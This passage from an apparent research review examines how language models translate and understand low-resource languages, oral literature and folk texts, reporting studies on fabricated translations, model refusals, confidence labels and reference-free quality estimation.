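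If so, we might expect models to answer "I don't know" more readily for rare dialect words than for idioms made from familiar words. "Schimmes" doesn't resemble any common German word, and a model might well detect that it has rarely or never seen it. "Attache ta tuque avec de la broche" is a grammatical sentence made of familiar words, and nothing in its wording suggests that the literal reading is wrong. Researchers could test this with the existing collections by allowing "I don't know" as an answer, asking for a confidence score, and mixing in some invented words and idioms. If a model confidently defined an invented item, they could tell that it was overclaiming without asking a native speaker to judge the definition.

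## Oral tradition and knowledge recorded by communities

Testers can look up most idioms and proverbs in a dictionary, but there is usually no such reference for a sung epic, a lament or a recipe dictated into a phone. Often only the people who perform these texts or grew up hearing them can say whether a model has understood them. Models also tend to receive them as transcripts, which leave out much of what the original listeners relied on.

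### What a transcript leaves out

Finnegan (1970) argues in *Oral Literature in Africa* that the performance of oral literature is part of the work. She quotes an account of a storyteller whose gestures often took the place of whole sentences. A transcript of that story leaves out what the gestures conveyed and doesn't show where anything is missing. Yoruba audiences tell some kinds of poetry apart by the performer's voice, while the words may be interchangeable, so a model that reads only the words may not be able to tell which kind it has. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes a similar problem in India, where much of the knowledge of indigenous communities is oral and its meaning depends on the setting.

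An oral tale often has no single correct version. Finnegan cites Junod, who heard the same Thonga tales from several tellers and never heard the same version twice. The wording, the order of episodes and sometimes the plot changed. The official reciters of Rwanda's historical poetry are an exception, because they memorise their texts. A model that knows a famous version of a tale may explain that one instead of the one it was given, and so miss a teller's new ending. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, models often gave a familiar interpretation of well-known passages and missed changes that the testers had made to them.

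Formulas are phrases or scenes that performers reuse and that mean more to a practised audience than their words do. Foley, in *Electronic Editions of Oral Poetry* (2003), gives examples from South Slavic epic. When a captive hero starts shouting in prison, the audience knows that he will get home. When an older man dismisses a young woman's warning with "You've dreamed a dream, so you're frightened", the audience knows that the warning is true and that many people will die. The line itself gives no clue to this meaning, so a model could translate it perfectly and leave its reader thinking that the danger is imaginary. Foley works out such meanings by comparing many performances.

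The words in folk songs can also be a problem for machine translation. Dvořáková, Aljanaki and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cross-cultural study of folksong lyrics with machine translation*, describe Korean song transcripts full of archaic words, dialect spelled by ear and obsolete sound-words, many of them missing from modern dictionaries. Estonian singers added syllables to words to keep the rhythm.

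Some meanings are missing from written records because people chose not to share them. Finnegan notes that performers may leave out obscenities, certain jokes or complex forms in front of children, missionaries or foreign students, and outsiders like these wrote many of the older transcripts. Some communities reserve the meaning of certain songs for particular people, such as initiates. If someone asks a model to explain one of those songs, "I don't know" may be the right answer, because a confident explanation would be either a guess or a disclosure the community didn't agree to.

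### Recipes in ten languages of eastern India

ELR-1000, the source of the earlier star fruit example, is a collection of 1,060 traditional recipes in Assamese, Bodo, Ho, Kaman Mishmi, Khasi, Khortha, Meitei, Mundari, Sadri and Santhali. Joshi and colleagues call all ten languages endangered, but Sadri has about 5 million speakers, whereas Kaman Mishmi is critically endangered. The contributors, 368 rural women and 26 men, documented their own cooking using a phone app that guided them with icons and spoken instructions. They could type, take photographs or talk, and about 65% of the recipe steps include speech.

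The researchers asked six models to translate recipes into English: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B. The models saw the text but not the photographs. In one condition, they received only the recipe and a request to translate it. In the other, they also received background on the language and its speakers, sample translations, and advice on preserving cultural terms and the structure of the recipe. Judges compared each translation with a human translation and scored it from 1 to 5 for adequacy, fluency, comprehensibility and cultural appropriateness.

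Across nearly all models and languages, scores for fluency and comprehensibility were higher than scores for adequacy and cultural appropriateness. Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood". In Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, the models invented entirely different recipes, and dishes made with silkworms became dishes of mushrooms or ordinary meat. Smaller errors could also change a dish. Models repeatedly translated "jhingi" as prawns, probably because the Hindi word for prawn is almost the same. (Jhingi is most likely the ridge gourd.)

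The instructions to the judges include a human and a machine translation of the same recipe. The human version is a simple dish of drumstick (the long pod of the moringa tree) with tomato, onion and turmeric. The machine version is a "vegetable curry" that boils for an hour. Its ingredients include soap nuts "for washing" and the line "Wait for the elderly to wake up". The model called the main ingredient "sujani" and added a note that this appeared to be a local term for certain vegetables or greens. The note is useful, since "sujani" was probably the drumstick, which has similar names in neighbouring languages. But it marks only that word as uncertain, which implies that the rest is reliable, so a reader might trust the invented parts more than if there had been no note.

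### What context added

All six models did better with the extra context. Mistral went from nonsense, with a score of 1.0, to usable translations with scores of 4.0 or more. Gemini now translated the star fruit correctly and kept the mortar and pestle, which it had earlier replaced with a cutting board. It still added a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

It isn't clear which part of the context helped. The sample translations were lines from recipes, such as "Grind the soaked rice and put it in a jar", so they showed the models what kind of text to expect. A model could use them to write a more plausible local recipe without understanding any more of the original. This should show up in the adequacy score, which depends on a comparison with the human translation, but it might not show up in the score for cultural appropriateness. The paper also prints only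 the background section for Sadri, not what the models were told about the other nine languages.

Context helped much less in *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), which tested five models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a closely related variety. People checked 200 sentences in each direction for invented or inconsistent content. They found it in about 13% to 14% of translations when the prompt included guidance on the dialect, and typically in 15% to 17% with other prompts. The models made far fewer gross errors in Sylheti to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The large gain on the recipes may therefore apply mainly to languages that a model translates very poorly without context.

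The researchers had only three recipes per language translated, because many contributors spoke only their own language and recruiting translators was not a focus. The finding that models invented whole recipes in Bodo therefore depends on three texts. Language models scored the translations, and people checked a sample of the scores, especially where the judges disagreed. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in one place, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the top-scoring translator, so its judge may have been the same model or a closely related one.

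That is a reason to doubt the ranking of the models more than the main finding. The judges compared two English texts, so they didn't need to know Bodo, and it is easy to notice that one recipe has silkworms and the other has mushrooms.

### The confidence labels

The prompt with context also required something close to a partial-understanding report. The model had to label its translation as high, medium or low confidence, give other possible interpretations of uncertain passages, and explain what made the text ambiguous. It also had to acknowledge when a text might need consultation with the community.

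Joshi and colleagues don't report the models' confidence labels, so we don't know whether the worst translations were marked as low confidence. The labels may not have been very informative anyway, because all six sample translations in the prompt were marked "High", and a model that copied the pattern would have put "High" on everything. Still, anyone with the original outputs could easily compare the labels with the scores. A new run should include samples marked "Low" to give the model examples of uncertain translations.

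### Folksongs checked by native speakers

Dvořáková and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini translate thousands of folksongs from five languages into English. For a sample of songs in each language, a native speaker who knew the repertoire marked which words mattered to the meaning and whether the translation got them right, then rated the translation as a whole from 0 to 5. The last column of the table shows how often the model refused to translate, calculated from the counts in the paper.

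| Language | Important words right | Overall rating | Songs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 97% | 3.67 | 5.8% |
| Dutch | 93% | 4.18 | 13.8% |
| Ukrainian | 90% | 3.32 | 5.8% |
| Korean | 79% | 3.00 | 7.9% |
| Estonian | 76% | 2.94 | 10.5% |

The speakers found invented content in the translations of 11 of 15 Estonian songs and 6 of 14 Korean ones. Both languages have far more text than Bodo, so the songs themselves seem to be part of the difficulty. But archaic and dialect words don't fully explain it. Songs with more non-standard language were translated only slightly worse (a rank correlation of −0.2), and some errors involved standard Estonian words with no exact English equivalent, such as "nadu" (a husband's sister) and "küdi" (a husband's brother).

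The model's refusals probably don't show that it recognized which songs it couldn't understand. If they did, it should have refused Estonian and Korean songs most often. It refused Dutch songs most often, even though Dutch had the highest overall rating. The researchers couldn't find the cause. One guess is that violent or bawdy lyrics triggered a safety filter.

A translation can also get most words right and still lose formulas. The Ukrainian translations got 90% of the important words right, but an annotator reported that they systematically lost diminutives and traditional formulas, and often replaced local terms with Western European ones. Every word of the South Slavic line about the dream could count as correct by this measure. The evaluation was also small, covering 584 to 1,396 words per language, usually with one annotator. When a second person marked the Ukrainian songs, the two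 agreed on 84% of the words that both considered important.

### Knowing about a tradition and retelling it

Other studies test what models know about a tradition. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2025) tests 31 models on 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural beings of Japanese folklore. GPT-4o drafted the questions from Wikipedia articles. In one, models had to pick the day on which the Ippondatara is especially likely to appear (20 December). The best model got about 64% of the questions right. A Japanese version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 62% overall but only 40% on yokai from Okinawa, which was once a separate kingdom. Only 15 questions were about Okinawan yokai, so this gap could be due to chance.

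The test is in Japanese, one of the best-resourced languages, and covers facts that scholars have already written down. To allow for variation between tellers, the questions are worded in terms of what people *often* say about a yokai. A model could do well and still be unable to follow someone telling a yokai story in an Okinawan language. The scoring also ignored any doubt the model expressed. The grading instructions included a sample answer, marked as correct, in which the model chose the right option but said it was making an educated guess. That made sense for a test of knowledge, but a study of confidence would have kept those answers separate.

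In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short pieces in the style of the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry or Bengali folk tales. He then used a program to measure how similar each piece was to English translations of authentic texts. On average, pieces from both models were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, so the models hadn't reduced all three to one generic Indian story. But the pieces for different traditions were also fairly similar to each other, scoring 0.52 to 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. Rathore calls this partial homogenisation. Its extent is hard to tell, because he doesn't report how similar the authentic texts from different traditions are to each other, and any two short pieces by the same model will share some of its style.

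When the prompts were in a regional language, similarity to the authentic texts fell from 0.73 to 0.47 for the Pabuji epic, from 0.62 to 0.50 for Tamil and from 0.67 to 0.39 for Bengali. Rathore acknowledges that much of this drop could come from the method. The program that measured similarity was trained mostly on English and other well-resourced languages, and it compared Hindi, Tamil and Bengali stories with English references, so an excellent Bengali story might have scored badly. The Pabuji prompts were also in Hindi, not in the language of the epic's singers.

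A model can answer questions about a culture correctly and still misrepresent it in a story. Rathore summarises a much larger study, TALES, in which 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of 540 model-written stories. Yet models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions about the same cultural content in English, and about 60% in Indian languages. Correct answers to factual questions about a tradition could therefore make a model's stories seem more reliable than they are.

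*Evaluating and Adapting Large Language Models to Represent Folktales in Low-Resource Languages* (Meaney, Alex and Lamb, 2024) tested how well models could classify Irish and Scottish Gaelic tales. *Synthesising a Corpus of Gaelic Traditional Narrative with Cross-Lingual Text Expansion* (Lamb, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write Gaelic stories as training data. Later models trained on such stories may become more fluent in the style without learning more about the tradition.

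### Following a story in Amharic

*AmharicStoryQA* (Azime, Angamo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a comprehension test. It gave seven open models Ethiopian folktales with 649 four-option test questions. Gemma models answered more than 80% correctly in Amharic. Most of the others scored between 20% and 35%, about the same as guessing, although they did well on the English versions of the same stories.

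Llama 3.1 8B answered 99% of the questions correctly in English. When the stories and questions were in Amharic, it answered 70% correctly with English instructions but only 38% with Amharic ones. The stories were the same in both cases, so the lower score doesn't measure how well the model understood them. After training on similar questions, the model scored about 80%.

Even this test uses written stories from a website rather than oral performances. Only about a fifth of the stories are from the Amhara region. Many come from regions such as Afar and Somali, where most people speak other languages, so the Amharic versions may already be translations.

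The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. They could have used the same probabilities to check whether models were less confident on the stories they misunderstood, but they report only accuracy.

### What other evidence suggests about confidence

A search found no studies that asked models how sure they were about oral texts. The nearest is probably *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which measures confidence in English and 16 African languages, but with exam-style questions. It also gives the models English machine translations of the African-language questions, to see whether the problem lies in reading the African language. A study of epics could do the same by comparing a model's confidence about an original transcript with its confidence about a good English translation. If the model misses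 a formula in both and is equally sure each time, the problem isn't just the language.

It is fair to conclude that a smooth translation of an oral text is almost no evidence of understanding, because the recipes and the songs both show this directly. It is also reasonable to expect models to be overconfident about formulas, because these are made of ordinary words, as the Quebec idiom about the woolly hat is. This expectation is based on how formulas work, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

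We can't tell whether a model's confidence would drop for a language as unfamiliar to it as Kaman Mishmi. LLaMA3's output probabilities showed low confidence in Yoruba, while stated confidence stayed high in the Korean test, and the same model might have low output probabilities and still state high confidence. Calibration figures from exams don't apply to oral tales either, because they depend on each question having a single right answer. A tale with many versions may have several good interpretations, or one that its tellers would rather not confirm.

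A language model's confidence in a transcript also doesn't show whether the transcript is right. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (Louw, Sharratt and colleagues, 2025) used speech recognition that got 28% of characters wrong in Afrikaans and 34% in isiXhosa. Young children's speech is hard to transcribe, and the system had only five minutes of transcribed speech in each language to learn from, so recordings of adult storytellers might be transcribed more accurately. But a language model that works from the text and not the recording can't take such errors into account unless the transcription program also gives it a measure of uncertainty.

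A first study of model confidence could use just a few dozen transcripts. Performers would mark the places where a formula, a missing gesture or an old word changes the meaning, and a model would mark the passages it was unsure of in the same transcripts. If the model marked mostly old words and few formulas, readers would know to distrust its unmarked passages that contain formulas.

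## What models produce when they translate languages they barely know

A model that can hardly read a Bodo recipe will still write a recipe as its translation, as with the silkworm dishes. Models also translate plain sentences about face masks and hand dryers that they can hardly read, so cultural content can't fully explain this behavior. Much of it comes from how models produce translations.

### How the English gets written

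A model writes a translation one token at a time, and chooses each token using both the source text and the English it has already written. If $S$ is the source and $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the translation $H$, the log-probability of the whole translation is

$$\log P(H \mid S) = \sum_{t} \log P(h_t \mid h_{<t}, S),$$

where $h_{<t}$ means the tokens before $h_t$. A French source rules out most continuations at each step. A source that the model can barely read rules out very few, so that

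$$P(h_t \mid h_{<t}, S) \approx P(h_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

When a model barely knows the source language, it mostly continues an English text, which it does extremely well. The resulting sentence can have a high probability and still have nothing to do with the source. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) describe this failure in translation from Sinhala, where output probability often follows the naturalness of the English more than its faithfulness. They use it to motivate a detector but don't test it directly. One way to test it would be to remove the source and measure how far the probability of the English falls.

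The model usually recognises part of the text, such as a number, a name or a common word, and builds a translation around it. One Dinka sentence in the pandemic study by Bansal and colleagues says that drive-in tests were available in several large cities as of 19 March. Gemini's version has many people being tested on "the 19th of the month of Kol" and then remembered in prayer. It kept the day and the testing, left out the drive-in sites and the cities, and added the prayer. The only sign that Gemini didn't understand the whole sentence is "Kol", which it probably copied from the Dinka. In another sentence, "with your history of diabetes" became "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" The model presumably recognised a word for sugar and made up a question around it. Many of the invented translations had religious themes, perhaps because Bible translations make up much of the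 text available in these languages.

Some broader evidence links poor coverage of a language to poor translation. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs. For each language, it measured the share of a model's vocabulary that the model uses when it splits 3,000 sentences into tokens. One small Qwen model used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens for Arabic, or 1.6%. The share was lowest for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, and translation scores dropped on the pairs that included them. The correlation between this share and an automatic quality score was between 0.47 and 0.72 for all but one model.

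The measure also depends on the writing system. French shares many tokens with English and Khmer shares almost none, so a language like Dinka, which uses the Latin alphabet, could look better covered than it is. The study can't show whether models would have expressed doubt. Some had added explanations to their translations, which interfered with the scoring, so Qian and Scherrer chose the prompt that produced the cleanest translation-only output.

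### Three ways to be wrong

Some output is unrelated to the source. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance powers as "The people have ten fingers and ten toes", then added a remark about counting them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke call such output "fully detached". Anyone reading a policy document would notice an error like this.

Other translations stay on topic but get the content wrong. A Dinka passage says that the World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls, but in Gemini's translation the organisation has not yet approved masks. A Kanuri sentence says that Turkey seized ventilators bound for Spain, but in Gemini's translation Turkey is sending them. Both mistranslations are plausible as news from 2020, so the context gives a reader no reason to suspect them.

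The third possibility is that the model translates the text correctly but adds something that isn't in it, like the prayer. This can be the hardest error to catch, because a reader who checks any other part of the sentence will find it correct.

These kinds of error overlap, and studies often count them together. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, annotators used one label for both invented and inconsistent content, so the Sylheti error rates given earlier don't show how many translations missed the topic entirely.

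### Pandemic information in 36 languages

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know which systems aid workers could use in the next pandemic. Their study first appeared in January 2026, and they ran the systems again in May and June. They had each system translate 2,100 sentences between English and 36 languages, using sources such as Wikipedia, medical papers and doctor–patient conversations. The languages range from Spanish and Hindi to ones that the charity Translators without Borders had made a priority, including Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

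A system counted as usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, borderline if it passed only one threshold, and unusable if it passed neither. For every widely used language, such as Swahili or Russian, at least one system was usable for translation both into and from English. About half of the priority languages had a usable system for translation into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation from English.

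The table shows results for the three weakest languages, translating into English. Each score is BLEU followed by chrF++.

| Language | Google | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Sentences Claude refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 26.4 / 47.3 | 21.3 / 42.4 | 17.0 / 35.9 | 18% |
| Kanuri | 24.5 / 46.3 | 12.3 / 32.2 | 12.3 / 31.3 | 35% |
| Dinka | 14.3 / 33.6 | 11.5 / 30.7 | 5.4 / 18.7 | 62% |

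GPT-5.4's Dinka scores are low partly because OpenAI's content filter blocked 28% of the sentences. Without those sentences, the scores would be 9.4 and 26.9, still far below both thresholds.

The language models translated medical conversation worst. In Dinka and Kanuri, they often invented translations for the entire conversational part of the test. This may be because lines such as "since you have a fever" are short and contain no names or numbers for a model to recognise. Gemini did better with Fulfulde, where it mostly got only the medical terms wrong. It translated a question about shortness of breath as "Is it okay if your breath runs out?", which a nurse could probably understand.

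Google's result for Fulfulde was borderline: it passed the chrF++ threshold but not the BLEU one. Gemini, which produced the death-toll sentence, passed neither. The BLEU threshold may be too strict. Four people's ratings of a sample of translations from other languages suggested a threshold of about 23.5, which would make Google usable for both Fulfulde and Kanuri. But that estimate comes from only seven combinations of system and language.

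Users also can't tell from an average score whether to trust a particular sentence. Microsoft's translations from Lingala passed both thresholds, but the raters found critical errors, such as misleading or incomprehensible text, in 7% of them. They found critical errors in 38% to 60% of Gemini's translations from Dinka, depending on the rater. The raters compared the output with the original English sentence, which an aid worker wouldn't have.

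### The model that said it didn't know Dinka

The prompt told every system to translate in one line "without any transliterations or explanations", so any expression of doubt broke the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 often expressed doubt anyway. It replied that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka and couldn't translate the line without risking "significant errors". GPT-4o refused to translate 3% of the Dinka sentences and 7% of the Kanuri sentences, and sometimes returned nothing. The study lists no refusals by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini never wrote a refusal, but it returned blanks for 55% of the translations into Dinka and 79% of those into Kanuri.

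Claude refused most often when translating from Dinka, where the other systems scored worst, and least often when translating from Fulfulde, where they scored best. This is some evidence that it refused more often when translation was harder. Its refusals matched the difficulty less well when it translated into these languages. Claude refused only 4% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Fulfulde, although no system with a published score reached 5 on BLEU, and at least one of its attempts repeated the same syllables over and over.

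Bansal and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so they classified all three languages as unsupported by Claude and published no scores for them. We therefore don't know whether Claude refused the sentences that it would have got wrong. Scoring the 38% of Dinka sentences that it didn't refuse would help to answer this. If those translations were no better than Gemini's, the refusals would show only that Claude was doubtful about Dinka in general.

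### Invented words in Irish

When a model translates into a low-resource language, it has to write in the language it knows less well, and it may invent words. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) looked for invented words in the Irish translations that GPT-4 and a smaller ChatGPT model, "Mini", produced from two technology articles and a talk on synthetic life. They found 73 invented nouns and verbs, 21 from GPT-4 and 52 from Mini.

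| English | Invented word | How it seems to have arisen |
|---|---|---|
| windmill | gaothmhoill | "wind" plus "delay", which in Irish looks like "mill" |
| blades | blaide | The English word respelled (the Irish is "lanna") |
| Archaea | seanríochtaí | "old" plus "kingdoms" |
| bending moments | laigeas | Looks Irish but has no meaning |
| you know | aknowimid | Perhaps "acknowledge" with an Irish verb ending |

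About half of the invented words (36) followed the rules of Irish word formation, including 71% of GPT-4's and 40% of Mini's. GPT-4, the better model, invented fewer words, but its inventions were harder to spot. A fluent speaker would notice "aknowimid", but a learner could easily mistake "blaide" for real Irish. Castilho and colleagues note that learners and other speakers adapt English words in similar ways, and leave open whether such inventions might spread or even fill gaps in technical vocabulary.

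These numbers don't show how often ChatGPT invents words in ordinary Irish. In a pilot test, general news produced no inventions of this kind, so the researchers chose technical texts likely to trigger them.

The researchers also gave the models little chance to express doubt. The prompt asked for the translation "without any additional comments". If a model left a word in English, a second prompt told it to translate the whole text again, including that word. A word left in English is a clear sign that the translator had no Irish word for it, and the second prompt removed that sign. Some of the 73 invented words may exist only because of the second prompt, though the researchers don't report how many. They had also dropped Copilot and Gemini after the pilot, partly because those two refused to translate so often. This made sense for a study of invented words, but it means the results don't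 cover the systems that were most willing to decline.

### Learning from a grammar book

For many endangered languages, the best available text is a linguist's grammar with a few hundred translated examples. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash three languages from such books: Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia; Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland; and Mandan, a Siouan language of the United States. They extracted example sentences, word lists and grammatical rules from each book, had Gemini create new sentences by swapping one word for another and applying the rules, and then trained it on the results. The table gives chrF++ scores for 500 other sentences from the same book.

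| Language | No training | Trained on real examples | Best result with created sentences | Grammar sections in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 11.3 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| Tuatschin | 22.3 | 26.4 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| Mandan | 10.5 | 13.1 | 16.4 | 11.2 |

The best results are well below the 45 that Bansal and colleagues required. Each comes from the best of 32 training set-ups for that language, and for Tuatschin and Mandan the average set-up did worse than training on the real examples alone.

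Ravikumar and colleagues describe the main failure in Kalamang as "hallucination under lexical uncertainty". When the model encountered an unfamiliar word, it repeated another word or inserted unrelated content. In their published examples, "That tooth of yours is bad" became "All the lobsters are dead", and a man's white teeth became a blue forehead. A sentence about giving each person one fruit became "(The child) has one hundred teeth". These are selected examples, and no speaker of the languages evaluated the output.

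The training probably made this worse in one respect, because every example paired a sentence with a complete English translation. The model never saw a case where the right response was to leave a gap or say that a word was unknown. The researchers don't report any refusals. The prompt used for the last column of the table came closer to showing what the model did and didn't understand. It supplied dictionary entries and told Gemini to list the known words before translating. Comparing that list with the translation would show which parts the model had supplied itself, but the study reports only translation scores.

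### When an addition belongs in the translation

Extra content in a model's translation sometimes comes from the source sentence. A model translated a Mandan sentence as "Cornsilk made him drink water," where the published translation is "He was drinking water." The name Cornsilk is in the Mandan sentence, but the human translator had replaced it with a pronoun. Anyone checking the output against the human translation would have marked the name as a fabrication.

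Good translators also add things on purpose. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), an April study from the translation company Language Weaver, gives several examples from English into Italian. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and translated "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner", additions that Italian readers need. But when a model translated a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch, it named the country as North Korea, though the English sentence doesn't name one.

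An addition is reasonable if the source, its context or common knowledge supports it. If the previous sentence had been about North Korea, naming the country would have been reasonable. Nobody can judge such cases from a single sentence, and in a low-resource language the person checking may not be able to read the context. Sometimes the translator has to add something. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that colloquial Sinhala often leaves out the subject, which English grammar requires, so a model has to decide who did what.

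Vasileva and Sim, among many others, tried to detect fabrications automatically. Their program looked for two or more consecutive Italian words with no English counterpart. In 197 translations, it found 17 of the 22 additions that human translators had marked, but it also flagged 59 translations in which they had marked none. Only three of those 59 were helpful expansions in the strict sense. Many of the others were ordinary differences between the languages, as when "get" needed three words in Italian. Ordinary translation therefore caused more of the false alarms than helpful additions did. That balance may have changed, since these translations date from 2023 and the helpful examples above come from newer models.

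The company has no separate category for a model expressing honest doubt. It counts a refusal or a comment on the translation as unwanted extra text, the same category as a long fabrication. That is reasonable when a customer will paste the output straight into a document, but Claude's warning about Dinka would have counted as an error.

Linguists can use brackets to mark words they add to a translation. The Kalamang grammar translates one example as "[In] this [picture there are] three bananas too". The trained model learned to add brackets, but not to use them for this purpose. In "(The child) has one hundred teeth", the brackets mark only the child as added, but the model invented the teeth too.

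## Estimating translation quality without a reference

An aid worker with an English translation of a Dinka leaflet usually has no correct version to compare it with. In quality estimation (QE), a program reads the source text and the translation, then predicts how a person who knows both languages would rate the translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" (we don't speak Italian), which a system translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A useful estimator would give this a low score, such as 25 out of 100, without seeing a correct translation.

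### Learning from human ratings

Most trained estimators learn from people's ratings of translations. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs yearly competitions that produce many of these ratings. For most languages, its annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score it on a slider from 0 ("broken") through 33 ("flawed") and 66 ("good") to 100 ("perfect"). For a few languages, they only mark errors, and the score drops by one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

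CometKiwi, which dates from 2022 and is still a standard baseline, shows how the training works. It starts with a multilingual encoder, a model that has learned from text in around 100 languages to turn a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its content. The encoder reads the source $S$ and the translation $H$ together, and a small network turns the resulting numbers into a score, $f(S,H)$. Training adjusts the program to bring its scores close to the human ratings $q$, by making the average squared error as small as possible:

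$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(S_i,H_i)-q_i\bigr)^2 .$$

A program trained this way gives a translation roughly the average rating of the training examples that look similar to it. If the encoder can't distinguish a good Fongbe translation from a bad one, both will get about the same score. CometKiwi was trained on ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection, so for most languages its scores depend on what carries over from the languages in that data.

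The alternative is to ask a large language model to judge the translation, which needs no ratings. GEMBA, from 2023, prompts a model for a score. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) has GPT-5.4 score each passage without listing errors. FACET, from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), sends three prompts to GPT-4.1 mini. The first has the model check whether the translation is well written, without showing it the source. The second has it compare the translation with the source, and the third has it check that names and terms stay the same throughout the document. The model rates each error from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the total, so a passage with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 gets −6.

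### A score is not a probability

A QE score also differs from a translator's own confidence. The estimator has no access to the translator's uncertainty between two words, and it may give a good translation a low score because it handles the language poorly. It may also detect an error that the translator made with full confidence.

Asking a model for its confidence in a finished translation blurs this difference. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) prompts a model to rate how certain it is that each word is correct, using a number from 0 to 1 or a letter from a to f. But the prompts attribute the translation to "an LLM", so even a model rating its own translation is probably doing something closer to QE than to reporting how certain it was while translating.

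Competitions mostly test whether an estimator ranks translations as people do, so an estimator can do well even if its scores aren't probabilities. RankedCOMET, an entry in the 2025 competition WMT25, replaced COMET's scores with their ranks within each language pair. COMET is a metric related to CometKiwi that also reads a human reference translation. RankedCOMET's result on individual passages was 0.539, the same as with the original scores. A high rankedCOMET score means only that a translation ranks above most others in that language. In Fongbe, where most translations may be useless, a translation with a high score could still be poor.

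Turning a score into the probability that people will accept a translation requires human ratings of similar texts in the same language. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 Hausa translations with a score of 0.8, but only 20 of 100 Fongbe translations with the same score. The estimator could still rank the translations perfectly within each language, but an application that showed "80% quality" for both would mislead Fongbe readers.

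Lavie and colleagues made a conversion of this kind, but for whole translation systems. They calculated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters also find a significant difference between them. For CometKiwi, this threshold is 0.048. It helps a company choose between two products, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular sentence is translated correctly, and it combines data from 14 language pairs.

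### What the 2025 competition found

WMT25, held in November 2025, covered 16 language pairs and had three main subtasks: predicting a quality score, marking the errors, and correcting them. The organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate. Entrants struggled with the range of languages in all three subtasks.

The table gives some results for predicting scores. The "systems" columns show how well an estimator identified the better of two translation systems. The "passages" columns show the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the estimator ranked the same way as a human rater, with ties allowed. Italian and Maasai are listed separately because they had no reference translations.

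| Estimator | What it reads | Systems, 14 pairs | Passages, 14 pairs | Systems, Italian and Maasai | Passages, Italian and Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.725 | 0.496 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.764 | 0.512 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.485 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.593 | 0.492 |
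| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | – | – |

Language models were good at picking the better translation system. For individual passages, which matter more to a reader, they matched the human ranking only about half the time. ChrF just counts overlapping characters, but it did better than any of the models because it could compare the translation with a human one.

Sentinel-cand never sees the source, so it can't measure whether a translation is faithful. The organisers include it to expose tests that reward the wrong things. It still beat CometKiwi in all four columns, and it stayed ahead at the system level when the organisers left out translation systems that had probably trained on automatic metrics. This is probably because badly written translations also tend to be less accurate, so judging the writing alone works fairly well on average. It would fail on the Fulfulde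 sentence about a death toll, whose English translation reads perfectly well. Specially designed tests in the same competition showed that current evaluation systems are susceptible to fluent but irrelevant text and agree poorly with human judgements in low-resource languages.

The results for Maasai are hard to judge because the table averages them with those for Italian. The Maasai translations were often very bad. Annotators frequently marked the entire passage as one error, in many cases because the system had invented the text.

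### Spotting the worst translations

People deciding whether to trust a translation may not care about small differences in quality, as long as they are warned when it is very bad. Lavie and colleagues tested how well estimators detect translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives each estimator's F1, which is high only if the estimator finds most of these translations and raises few false alarms.

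| Estimator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
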